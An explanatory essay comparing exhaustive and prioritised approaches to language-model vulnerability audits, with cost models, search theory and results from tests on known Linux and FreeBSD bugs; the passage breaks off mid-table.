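# Scanning all the code or selecting targets first: cost and yield in language-model vulnerability audits

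## How a language-model code audit works and where its costs arise

In a language-model code audit, a large language model, a program that generates text and code, reads a project's source code and reports possible security flaws, or vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that results from an exploitable weakness and harms a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program keeps a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a CVE ID, usually just called "a CVE", such as CVE-2021-29599, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Researchers also use the catalogue to test tools, by running them on code from before a repair and checking whether they find the flaw.

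Static analysis tools, which automated code auditing before language models existed, examine code without running it, usually by applying rules written in advance. A classic rule, given by Liu and Böhme (2026) in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, treats code as suspicious if it uses a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that it is valid, when the programmer checks the same pointer elsewhere. Simpler tools examine each function (a named block of code that other code can call) separately. More thorough ones follow data between functions along a call graph, which shows which functions call which others.

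Some vulnerabilities are hard to capture in a general rule. Liu and Böhme describe a login function that followed good practice by returning the same error for a wrong name and a wrong password, but took a different amount of time in each case, so the delay revealed which accounts existed. A language model can find such a flaw without a rule, which is a large part of why people now use models to scan whole codebases.

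A large codebase can have tens of thousands of files. The auditor can give the model every file, which is called an exhaustive scan, or first use a cheaper stage to rank or discard files, which is called a prioritised search. Knowing how each approach spends money helps in comparing them, and one small piece of code is enough to show this.

### One function, from selection to repair

The example code comes from *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* by Madugula, an engineer at the network-security company SonicWall, who invented it to explain the company's audit pipeline. The function belongs to a web management interface written in C. It takes text that a user controls, replaces special characters with longer codes so that a browser displays them safely, and copies the result into a buffer, a reserved block of memory. The replacement can turn one character into seven, but the function doesn't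 check that the buffer is big enough. If the copy runs past the end, it overwrites whatever lies next in memory. Whether that can happen depends on how much memory the callers reserved, which the function's own code doesn't show.

SonicWall has no selection stage and sends every C file to a model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic first have the model score each file from 1 to 5, then start the search with the highest-scoring files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Other projects use a reachability filter, which keeps only code that an outsider's input can reach. Scoring files with a model uses tokens, whereas a filter built on static analysis mostly takes computing and someone's time to set up.

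Models process text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters of English. Providers usually charge more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fort's *System Over Model* lists $0.20 and $1.25 for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

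A source file of 40,000 characters is about 10,000 tokens if code has as many characters per token as English. Reading it once costs eight cents at the Fable price and a fifth of a cent at the nano price. If Fable then generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and report, that output costs another twenty cents. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its visible answer, count as output, so a three-line verdict can cost more than reading the file. OpenAI warns that a lower price per token does not always make a job cheaper, because some models use more tokens than others for the same task.

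**Scan.** Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reads the file containing the encoding function and returns a structured report that lists a missing bounds check, reachability over the network, and a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The report is a candidate, meaning a possible bug that nobody has confirmed. SonicWall's scan is a single-pass read, which makes one model call per file, or a fixed few. Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, built a scanner called nano-analyzer that is also single-pass. One call produces a security briefing on the file, and a second uses the briefing to look for bugs. The model never runs code or directs the search.

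For an agent run, Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads code, forms a hypothesis, runs the program to test it, adds debugging code if that helps, and finishes with either a bug report or a statement that it found no bug. The price of an agent run is harder to predict than that of a single-pass read, which depends largely on the length of the file. An agent run can take few steps or very many, and each step normally sends the earlier ones to the model again as input, often at a discount. The machine on which the program runs also costs money.

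**Automatic filtering.** SonicWall next gives the candidate to a model from another developer, DeepSeek R1, on the theory that two model families rarely report the same false bug. R1 also classifies the candidate as a real bug. A compiler tool then extracts the function and every definition it depends on, and a third model, OpenAI's o1, reaches the same result from that code. After that, an agent, Claude Code, gets access to the whole codebase and traces the function's callers. It finds eleven places that call the function, and each reserves nine times the length of the input. The worst case needs only seven times, so the candidate was a false alarm.

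Caller tracing also costs tokens, and at SonicWall it uses most of them. Madugula calls it the slowest and most expensive of the nine stages, and a significant fraction of the eligible findings are still waiting for it. SonicWall combines the two strategies by scanning every file with a cheap read, then using the candidates from that read to decide where to send the expensive agent.

If one caller appears to have reserved too little memory, the next step is to confirm the error. For memory errors, this is usually done with a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of a program that reports such errors as they happen. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* detects reads and writes outside a buffer and uses of memory that the program has already released. It typically halves the program's speed, which adds to the computing cost. Getting an unfamiliar program to build and finding an input that triggers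 the error take more tokens or an engineer's time.

A sanitizer only catches errors that a test triggers, so a run without errors doesn't rule out a candidate vulnerability. It also can't detect mistakes about permissions. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that one web application let ordinary users grant rights they should not have had, which was checked by reading the code and trying it on a test copy. "Confirmed" can therefore mean a reproducing test, an expert's judgement or a maintainer's agreement, which are different kinds of evidence.

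**Human review.** SonicWall files surviving findings as tickets with the reasoning from every stage attached, and a developer spends time deciding whether each is worth acting on. Carlini and colleagues pay outside security contractors to validate reports before they reach a project's maintainers, who then have to spend time reading them too.

**Repair.** A developer writes a patch, and somebody checks that it works. SonicWall does part of this check with a model-based tool that compares the patch with the original ticket and marks it as a pass, a partial fix or a failure. The tool uses some tokens, but writing, testing and releasing the patch still mostly take developers' time.

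### Counting true and false reports

Precision and recall measure how well a scan does. Precision is the share of its reports that are real, and recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that it reports. If a codebase contains ten real vulnerabilities and a scan produces 40 reports, eight of them real, its precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

If an automatic filter then throws out 24 of the false reports and, by mistake, two of the real ones, 14 reports remain, six of them real. Precision rises to 43% and recall drops to 60%. Reviewers have about a third as much to read, but the two vulnerabilities whose reports were thrown out stay in the code.

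Selection can also lose bugs before the scan starts. If it keeps half the files and those files contain nine of the ten bugs, its capture rate is 90%. A scan limited to those files cannot have a recall above 90%, however good the model is.

Recall and precision are both hard to measure on real code. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a live codebase contains, so researchers measure recall on bugs that already have a CVE. Precision is hard to measure because a report that matches no known bug may still describe a real one. Liu and Böhme found many such reports reasonable and decided that they could not compute precision automatically. They instead use "overhead", the number of reports someone must read for each known vulnerability found. In the made-up example, overhead is 40 divided by 8, or five. They acknowledge that this measure is pessimistic, because it treats every unmatched report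 as false.

### Two meanings of triage

People in this field use "triage" for two jobs, one before the scan and one after it. In proposals to "triage first", it means choosing what to scan, which is more clearly called "selection". In a bug queue, it means report review, or sorting reports into real, false, duplicate and unimportant ones.

CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, uses "triage" in the bug-queue sense. One version of its guidance lists "Validation and Triage" after discovery and reporting, and a newer version, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, renames the step "Validation and Prioritization". In the "skeptical triage" stage of Fort's scanner, a model reviews reports. noperator, a developer of security tools, uses one ranking method to select targets and to prioritise vulnerability candidates, but lists the two jobs separately.

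The choice between the two strategies depends largely on whether model budget or reviewers' time is scarcer. If the model budget is the limit, selection saves money but misses any bugs in the discarded files. That reason for selecting disappears once tokens are cheap enough. But reviewers' hours don't get cheaper along with tokens, and a cheap scan can still produce more reports than anyone has time to read. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Nicholas Carlini on several hundred Linux kernel crashes that he had not sent to the maintainers because he hadn't had time to check them. Selection may also reduce the review work, since scanning fewer files should produce fewer reports. A better filter after the scan may do the same without leaving code unscanned.

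### Functions, files and entry points

Every audit also needs a unit of analysis, the piece of code from which one model call or agent run starts. A single function is short, takes few tokens to read, and gives a report an exact location, but the evidence needed to judge it is often elsewhere in the code. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined the most popular datasets for training and testing vulnerability detectors and found that more than 90% of the functions could not be judged without further context. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero, but every caller may already rule out zero.

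Missing context can also hide real bugs. *VULPO* (2025) describes a function that uses a helper's result without checking it. The helper can return nothing when memory runs out, but only the code further down the call graph shows this. Given the function alone, a small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently predicted that the code was safe.

Liu and Böhme still scan one function at a time but change what the tool reports. It lists the conditions under which the function would be unsafe, and someone then checks whether the callers allow them. This moves the work of finding the context from the scan to the review.

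Most scans that people call exhaustive go file by file. Fort's does, and so did Carlini's search of the Linux kernel, in which a short script started a new agent run for each source file with a hint to look there. A file includes at least some of the context that a lone function lacks, such as neighbouring functions, shared definitions and callers. That is a decent reason to scan by file, though practitioners tend to give more practical ones. Carlini and colleagues assign each agent its own file so that many can run at once without finding the same bug hundreds of times. Madugula reports that SonicWall had to move from files to functions for its deeper checks because some files were too long for the models to take in at once, and that the team came to prefer working by function.

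Even with the whole file in its input, a model can evidently fail to trace a function's callers. In the SonicWall example, the first model had the whole file and still raised the false alarm. Madugula describes the function as local to its file, so all eleven calls would have been in the model's input. Because the example is constructed, it can't show how often this happens.

In an agent run, the model starts from one file but can open any others it needs. A run on one file may therefore use a few thousand tokens in a single-pass scan and far more in an agent run, so costs per file are not directly comparable between the two kinds of scan.

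Some audits start from entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. Carlini and colleagues do this in an internal benchmark with roughly 7,000 entry points across about a thousand open-source projects. GitHub has a model divide a project into components, record each component's entry points and intended use, and suggest which kinds of flaw it is likely to contain. A separate task then audits each suggestion. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, runs one hunting agent for each attack class, a family of related flaws.

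An audit that starts from entry points is already somewhat selective, because it is unlikely to examine code that no entry point leads to. This lowers the cost, whereas pairing each area with each attack class raises it, so ten areas and eight classes require eighty runs. GitHub recommends repeating an audit of the same code, ideally with a different model, because a second run can sometimes give entirely different results.

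## A cost model for scanning everything or selecting first

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much money selection saves and how many bugs it misses. Suppose a codebase has N units and B bugs, with at most one bug per unit. A deep scan costs c per unit, reports a share r of the bugs in the units it reads, and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. Reviewing each report costs h, and the reviewer always judges it correctly.

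An exhaustive scan pays c for every unit and h for every report:

Bugs found = rB

Total cost = Nc + h[rB + f(N − B)]

A prioritised search first pays s per unit to rank or filter the whole codebase. Selection keeps a share q of the units, and those contain a share g of the bugs (the capture rate). The deep scan reads only the units that remain:

Bugs found = rgB

Total cost = Ns + qNc + h[rgB + f(qN − gB)]

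The cost per bug is the total cost divided by the number of bugs found. Selecting targets first lowers it only if the selection does better than chance. A random 5% of the units would contain about 5% of the bugs, so each bug would cost the same as in an exhaustive scan, plus its share of the cost of selection.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use a longer version of this sum that includes the costs of generating candidates, validating them, establishing their impact, preparing a fix, and the maintainers' work of reviewing and releasing it. Their cost per validated finding includes only the first two, which correspond to scanning and report review here.

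### An invented example

This example uses an invented codebase with 20,000 functions and 20 bugs. The deep scan costs $0.05 per function, finds half the bugs in the functions it reads, and falsely flags 2% of the clean ones. Reviewing a report costs $50. Selection costs $0.002 per function and keeps 5% of the functions, which contain 70% of the bugs.

| | Exhaustive scan | Prioritised search |
|---|---|---|
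| Selection | none | 20,000 × $0.002 = $40 |
| Deep scan | 20,000 × $0.05 = $1,000 | 1,000 × $0.05 = $50 |
| Bugs found | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 14 = 7 |
| False reports | 0.02 × 19,980 = 399.6 | 0.02 × 986 = 19.7 |
| Report review | 409.6 × $50 = $20,480 | 26.7 × $50 = $1,336 |
| Total cost | $21,480 | $1,426 |
| Cost per bug | $2,148 | $204 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 26% |

The exhaustive scan costs about $21,500 and finds 10 bugs, while the prioritised search costs about $1,430 and finds 7. The three extra bugs therefore cost about $20,050, or roughly $6,700 each. The exhaustive scan's average is only $2,148 per bug because it includes the seven that were cheap to find.

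Almost all the money goes on reviewing false reports. Scanning a clean function costs five cents, but the 2% chance of a false report that takes $50 of someone's time adds a dollar on average. Making the deep scan ten times cheaper would reduce the exhaustive total by only about 4%, from $21,480 to $20,580, and a free scan would still leave $20,480 in review costs.

An automatic check between the scan and the reviewer saves far more. Suppose it costs $1 per candidate, keeps every real bug and removes 95% of the false reports. Checking the exhaustive scan's 410 candidates costs $410 and leaves ten real reports and about 20 false ones, which cost another $1,499 to review. Including the $1,000 scan, the total is about $2,900 for the same ten bugs.

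The same check cuts the cost of the prioritised search to $516, so the three extra bugs now cost about $800 each. It also makes the price of scanning matter more, since a tenfold cut in c would now save $900 out of $2,900, or 31%. Cheaper inference does little to reduce the total cost of an exhaustive scan when reviewers have to check many false reports, but it helps a lot once another step has removed most of them.

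The invented review cost is at the low end of one published range. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to validate a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, or $50 to $500 per report. At $500, the exhaustive scan without the check would cost $205,800.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real test of checks like the $1 one in the example. The study compared several ways of using language models to sort 433 alarms from a static analysis tool at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Of those alarms, 328 were false, and developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. The best method, which combined a language model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. Across all the methods, the cost per alarm ranged from $0.0011 to $0.12,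 so the example's $1 per check looks high.

Those alarms covered only three kinds of bug, though, and a check can't be expected to keep every real bug. If the example's check wrongly discarded one real bug in ten, the exhaustive scan would find nine bugs at $318 each instead of ten at $291. The loss is easy to overlook because the cost per bug barely changes.

Caleb Gross, the developer known as noperator, offers a rough comparison for the cost of selection. He has a model rank small batches of items, then shuffles the items and repeats until the top ones stand out. Ranking about 600 internet domain endings this way probably cost around ten cents, or $0.00017 per item. A function is much longer than a domain ending, so $0.002 per function seems plausible if the model sees a short summary, but too low if it reads all the code.

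### When to stop scanning

Whether the three extra bugs are worth $6,700 each depends on V, the value of finding a bug. The same question applies to a single unit. Let p be the probability that the unit contains a bug. Scanning it produces an expected value of prV. It costs c, plus h whenever the scan produces a report, which happens with probability pr + (1 − p)f. The unit is worth scanning if

prV > c + h[pr + (1 − p)f]

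In the example, the selected functions have an average p of 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%, and the discarded ones average 6 in 19,000, or about one in 3,200. If finding a bug is worth $5,000, the rule's break-even point is a p of about one in 2,400. The selected functions' average is well above that, but the discarded functions' average is below it. At $10,000 per bug, the break-even point drops to about one in 4,700, and scanning everything becomes worthwhile.

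Now let c fall to zero. Dividing both sides by V, and then by the probability of a report, gives

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f] > h/V

The left side is the expected precision of reports on that unit. Even when scanning is free, a report is worth reading only if its chance of being real is greater than h/V, which is 1% for a $50 review and a $5,000 bug. The exhaustive scan's reports are above this threshold on average, with a precision of 2.4%. But the 383 reports from the discarded functions include only three real bugs, a precision of 0.8%, so they are not worth reading.

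In the example, making the scan free moves the cut-off only from one in 2,400 functions to one in 2,500. Adding the $1 check moves it to about one in 20,600, because the reviewer then spends much less time on each clean function.

When scanning is cheap, an auditor can apply the cut-off after the scan, scanning everything and then using the ranking to decide which reports to read first. In the example, this finds the same seven bugs for $950 more than the prioritised search, or $95 more if scanning gets ten times cheaper. In return, the auditor gets 383 more reports that a cheap check can sort through, and each report is better evidence of whether its function has a bug than a quick ranking could be. Very cheap inference therefore removes most of the reason to select code before the scan, but selecting reports afterwards is still useful. A reviewer with time for 27 reports would find seven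 bugs by following the ranking, and on average fewer than one by picking reports at random.

### The same problem in search theory

Operations researchers worked on this problem before language models existed. In *Search Theory*, Richardson (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues, who studied antisubmarine warfare for the US Navy during the Second World War. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) describes the basic problem as dividing limited search effort to maximize the chance of finding an object.

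In one standard search problem, an object is in one of several boxes. The searcher knows the probability p that each box contains the object, the time c it takes to search each box, and the probability r that a search of the right box succeeds. David Blackwell and Black solved this problem independently in the 1960s. Lidbetter (2025) explains in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* that the searcher should always choose the box with the highest chance of success per unit of time. For a code audit, this means ranking units of code by pr/c and lowering a unit's p each time a search of it finds nothing.

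That rule assumes there are no false alarms. Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, added them. In their example, a sensor searches city blocks for a hostage, and a ground team investigates every detection. The team makes no mistakes, but clearing a block after a false detection takes time. They proved that the fastest search always goes next to the block with the highest value of

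pr / (c + fh)

where c is the time the sensor needs and h is the time the team needs to clear the block. If clearing takes far longer than sensing, c stops mattering and the ranking becomes pr/f. If clearing costs nothing and every block takes equally long to search, ranking by pr alone is best whatever the number of searches available.

The stopping rule for audits contains the same ratio. When p is small, it reduces to scanning a unit if pr/(c + fh) is greater than 1/(V − h). In the example, the selected functions yield one bug per $150 spent on scanning and false reports, and the discarded ones yield one per $6,650. Iida (1984) also studied searches with a running cost and a reward for success. The reward corresponds to V, and if it is large enough, the searcher should continue until they find the object.

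Unlike a hostage search, an audit continues after the first success. Richardson still listed searches with several targets, or with false targets, among the field's unsolved problems. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, showed that with several objects, even slight uncertainty about how they are distributed can make the best order very different from the classical one. This seems relevant to code, where finding one bug often suggests that the same programmer made similar mistakes nearby. The best plan also generally depends on how many false targets the searcher has already found, according to *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*. Ranking by pr/(c + fh) is a sensible starting point for an audit, but nobody has shown that it is optimal there.

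### Running the scan again

Search theory can also be used to decide when to search the same place again. When a scan with r = 0.5 finds nothing in a function, the chance that the function has a bug drops by about half. In the example, a selected function starts out about 44 times as likely to contain a bug as a discarded one. Its chance falls below that of a discarded function only after six unsuccessful reads, so the best plan is to read each selected function up to six times before reading any discarded one. Richardson describes this pattern as typical of good search plans, which keep returning to the likeliest areas and widen the search as more effort becomes available.

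The calculation assumes that every run is an independent chance to find the bug. Let p now stand for the probability that one run finds a given bug. The chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, two runs find 75% of the bugs, three find 87.5% and five find 97%. Scanning the 1,000 selected functions twice would find 10.5 of the 20 bugs on average, slightly more than a single exhaustive scan. It would cost about $2,620, even with nearly twice as many false reports, compared with $21,480 for the exhaustive scan.

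Runs tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose half the bugs are easy and half are hard, and each run has a 90% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. One run still finds half the bugs, but two find 59%, five find 70% and ten find 83%, whereas the formula with p = 0.5 gives 99.9% for ten. If the model can never find the hard bugs, more runs can't raise the total above 50%.

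Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in mathematics problems and in attempts to get past models' safety training. On each individual problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improved far more slowly because a small share of them had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the share of problems still unsolved after a large number of attempts, k, falls in proportion to k^−α, where α depends on how common the very hard problems are. If α is 0.5, halving the share of missed bugs takes four times as many runs.

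Code scans show a similar gap between the formula and the results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, and the ten runs together produced 243 different ones, so an average run reported about 55% of the total. If every finding had had the same independent 55% chance of appearing, a second run would have added about 60 new ones, but it added 32. Of the 243, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Nearly all the differences came from the model judging the same candidate to be a bug in one run and a false positive in another. Nobody had confirmed all these findings as bugs, so the extra ones may not include many real vulnerabilities.

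Results from tests with known bugs differ on how much repeating a scan helps. *HoF-Bench* (2026) ran each scan four times. Of the combinations of model, vulnerability and context that succeeded at least once, 62% succeeded in only some of the runs, so a single run would have missed many of them. But in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models that found a known bug usually found it every time. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with only 22 of the 161 other reports. Repeating the scan therefore mostly added more of these other reports to review.

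The Snyk result also suggests using repeated runs to filter reports. Keeping only the reports that appeared in all five runs would have preserved 134 of the 158 known bugs and removed 139 of the 161 other reports. However, some of those 139 may have been real bugs, since the list of known bugs came from the security company Snyk's scanner.

A different model can find bugs that another run of the same model would miss. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations twice each. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws, counted by root cause, while the best single configuration found 160 in its two runs. For 38 of the 265, only one model found the flaw. Outside code, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model made such similar forecasting errors that they were equivalent to only about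 1.4 independent forecasters.

Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may also fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. In an audit, a second model can catch bugs that the first misses because of its particular weaknesses, but it probably won't help much with bugs that are hard for every model.

### Ranking by complexity and change history

A prioritised search needs an estimate of p for each unit before the deep scan. Software engineers made such estimates long before language models, reasoning that complicated code is harder to get right and that every edit is another chance to make a mistake. One common measure is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is usually one more than its number of yes-or-no branches. Others come from the project's change history, such as how often and how recently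 developers have edited a file, and how many people have worked on it. A statistical model trained on past bugs can combine these measures into a ranking.

These measures cost almost nothing to compute, so s is close to zero and the main question is how many of the bugs are in the top of the ranking. An old objection is that they favour long functions, which take longer to inspect. This matters less when review is the main expense. Suppose a long function is twice as likely to contain a bug as a short one but costs ten times as much to scan, $0.50 instead of $0.05. If both have a 2% chance of a false report, and this adds $1.00 to the expected cost of each, the totals are $1.50 for the long function and $1.05 for the short one. The long function should still be scanned first, because it offers twice the chance of a bug for 43% more money.

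A more serious problem is that some vulnerable code is simple. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a short function that changes a timeout setting in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. Every line is correct, but the function lacks a check to reject callers with read-only access. It has few branches, so a ranking by complexity would probably put it near the bottom.

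Their tool, Antaeus, uses a language model for selection instead. It first applies loose keyword filters, then gives the model each remaining function's signature and the names of the functions it calls. Two passes, one for access-control flaws and one for information leaks, reduced 186,859 functions to 6,112 and kept all 35 known vulnerable ones, so q was 3.3% and g was 100%. With only 35 cases, however, the true capture rate could be as low as about 92%, and the filters targeted just those two kinds of flaw.

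The deep scan then found 20 of the 35 flaws and produced 1,732 reports that matched no known flaw. The model calls cost about $530. At the example's $50 per report, reviewing all 1,752 reports would cost $87,600, so review can make up most of the total cost even when selection is very good.

### What the model leaves out

The cost model uses the same false-report rate for all code. However, selected code tends to handle logins or untrusted input, and a scanner may well produce more false reports there. Antaeus produced about 28 unmatched reports for every 100 functions it analysed. In the invented example, raising the false-report rate for the selected functions from 2% to 10% would increase the cost of the prioritised search from $1,426 to $5,370.

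The cost model also leaves out duplicate reports of a bug, which take time to review and usually add nothing. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a theoretical study of schemes that pay outsiders for reporting bugs, assumes that the review burden grows in proportion to total search effort, but acknowledges that duplicates may make it grow faster. Repeated false reports can be easier to handle. Antaeus compares similar operations within a project and drops a report that recurs across many of them, since it probably reflects the project's normal practice. This removed 25% of the false reports without losing any of the 20 vulnerabilities.

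The stopping rule gives every bug the same value V, but bugs differ in severity. Pesoli and colleagues count 22 accepted vulnerabilities among Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports to Mozilla, which rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. That is about five reports per vulnerability, but eight per high-severity one. An auditor who cares mainly about severe bugs should rank units by the chance of a bug multiplied by its likely value. If selection favours exposed code, the bugs it misses may be worth less than the ones it finds. In the example, paying about $20,050 for three bugs would be a waste if all three were minor, but would be justified if one were worth $50,000.

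Finally, the cost model places each bug in a single unit. Some bugs exist only because of how two functions work together, so a single-pass read of either function may miss them. An agent run that starts from one function can follow the call to the other, so selection needs to keep only one of the two. If selection keeps each function independently with a 70% chance, it keeps at least one 91% of the time. A scan that needs both functions in the selected set gets them only 49% of the time. The same ranking can therefore have a very different capture rate depending on what the deep scan can read.

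## Tests on known bugs: what happens when the model sees more code

In a test on a known bug, the tester can give the model the same bug with different amounts of surrounding code. This is the most direct way to find out whether models miss bugs because they have too much to read. The main weakness of these tests is that whoever prepares the input knows where the bug is and has already done part of the search.

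### A Linux bug in 3,300 lines, then in 12,000

In the best-known early test, from May 2025, Heelan used a bug he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). The bug is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory it has already released. It can occur when a user logs in through Kerberos, an authentication system.

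Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model the code that handles the login command, the functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. The total was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He told the model to look for use-after-free bugs, explained what ksmbd does and how someone might attack it, and urged it to report nothing rather than a false bug. The model had no tools and could not run code. He sent the same prompt 100 times.

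Heelan counted 8 runs in which o3 found the bug, 66 in which it reported no bug, and 28 false reports. Those figures add up to 102 rather than 100, and he doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. The gap between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance, though Heelan saw it as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

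He then gave o3 the code for every ksmbd command at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran it another 100 times. It found the Kerberos bug once, compared with 8 times on the smaller input. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, though a single success gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The model used an average of about 340,000 input tokens per find with the smaller input and 10 million with the larger one.

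In one run on the larger input, the model also reported a use-after-free in the code for logging off. Heelan hadn't known about this bug, which became CVE-2025-37899. The report also showed him that his proposed repair for the Kerberos bug was incomplete. The model found the known bug about eight times as often with the smaller input, but it couldn't have found the new one there, because Heelan had built that input around a different command and it left out the code for logging off.

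Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 "in this case", without showing the calculation. He is probably referring to the larger test, where two of the 100 runs produced a useful report. If so, the ratio means one useful report per 50 runs, not per 50 false reports, since many runs may have reported nothing. In the smaller test, the ratio of real to false reports was 8 to 28, or 1 to 3.5, and all eight real ones described the same bug. Replying to a reader, Heelan argued that even 99% nonsense would be acceptable if something could filter it out, but his test had no such filter.

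The drop from 8 to 1 in Heelan's results is evidence for giving the model less code at a time, but it doesn't show that a tool should select some code and skip the rest. He was imagining a tool that would prepare every command's code in the same way and send each piece to the model in turn, which is an exhaustive scan with small units. The input also contained a hint that a real tool wouldn't have, since Heelan chose to follow function calls to a depth of three because this bug required it.

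### From 1,722 warnings to one bug

Caleb Gross (noperator) wanted a tool that could choose the code by itself. Later in 2025, he described in *slice* how his tool Slice found the same Kerberos bug. He started with the kernel directory that contains ksmbd, which has 58 files, 26,400 lines and about 204,000 tokens.

Slice first searched the code with a query in CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool. The query returned 1,722 places where the program might use memory after releasing it. Slice then kept only those where a chain of at most three calls connected the function that releases the memory to the one that uses it, which left 217. For each of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked whether the release and the use involved the same object and could happen in that order, and nine passed. The larger GPT-5 model examined those nine in depth and kept one, the Kerberos bug.

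He ran this ten times, and Slice found the bug every time, at an average cost of $3.35. One run also returned a second possible bug, which he had not yet reviewed. This success rate isn't directly comparable with Heelan's 8 out of 100, because the two tests used different models and gave them different tasks. GPT-5 had to judge a specific suspicion about two named places in the code, whereas o3 had to form the suspicion itself. Every Slice run also began with the same 217 warnings, so the ten successes show that the models judged this bug consistently but are weak evidence of how often the query would catch other bugs.

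The query also benefited most from knowing the answer. CodeQL's built-in queries for this kind of flaw missed the bug, so noperator wrote his own, made it wide enough to catch a use-after-free that spans several functions, and checked that the known bug was among the results. Someone looking for unknown bugs can't make that check, so they can't tell when a query is wide enough. He also took the bug type and the call depth from Heelan's test and knew which directory to search. He inverted the instructions that include some sections only in certain builds, so that CodeQL would read code it would otherwise have skipped.

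In a later talk, noperator had a model rank about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel as targets, and ksmbd came out near the top. That suggests a ranking could have led him to the right directory. But he also said that when a ranking doesn't show what he wants, he changes the prompt until the results look more like what he expects.

Slice's filters would probably discard Heelan's second bug, in which one connection frees memory while another is still using it, so no chain of calls has to link the function that frees the memory to the one that uses it. A rule that works well for one use-after-free can remove a whole group of others, which a test with a single target can't reveal.

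The 217 excerpts sent to GPT-5 mini contained about 395,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as the whole directory, presumably because many of them repeated the same functions. Slice therefore saved money by sending few cases to GPT-5, at about 19 cents per case, and not by reducing the amount of code the models read. Sending all 217 to GPT-5 would have cost roughly $41, so Slice saved about $38. That is less than the $50 it costs to review one report in the invented example, so the more useful result is probably that the reviewer had only one report to read.

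### One FreeBSD file, then fifty

In April 2026 a bug in the FreeBSD operating system, CVE-2026-4747, became the usual test case. Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was offering only to selected organisations, had found the bug, which had been in FreeBSD's network file server for 17 years. The server copies a login credential from a network message into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits.

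In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models only the vulnerable function and told them that the credential's length came from the network. All eight reported the overflow, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. After a reader pointed out that this model also reported a bug in the repaired function, Fort tested both versions again, three times each. Most of the models still found fault with the repaired code, usually arguing that the length could be negative, which its data type rules out. A report on the vulnerable function is much weaker evidence of detection if the model gives nearly the same report after the repair.

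A week later, Fort tested whole files with nano-analyzer. It first writes a briefing on the file, noting where outside input enters and which buffers have a fixed size. It then searches the file for bugs, with a prompt that adds worked examples of common memory errors. In the third stage, a model reviews each candidate bug over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence, such as a check elsewhere that would make the code safe. A final call accepts or rejects the candidate.

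Fort ran six models on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file before and after the repair, three times each. The table compares the results with those from his test on the function alone. It shows how often each model reported the bug in the vulnerable code and how often it correctly did not report it in the repaired code.

| Model | Vulnerable function alone | Repaired function alone | Vulnerable file | Repaired file |
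|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
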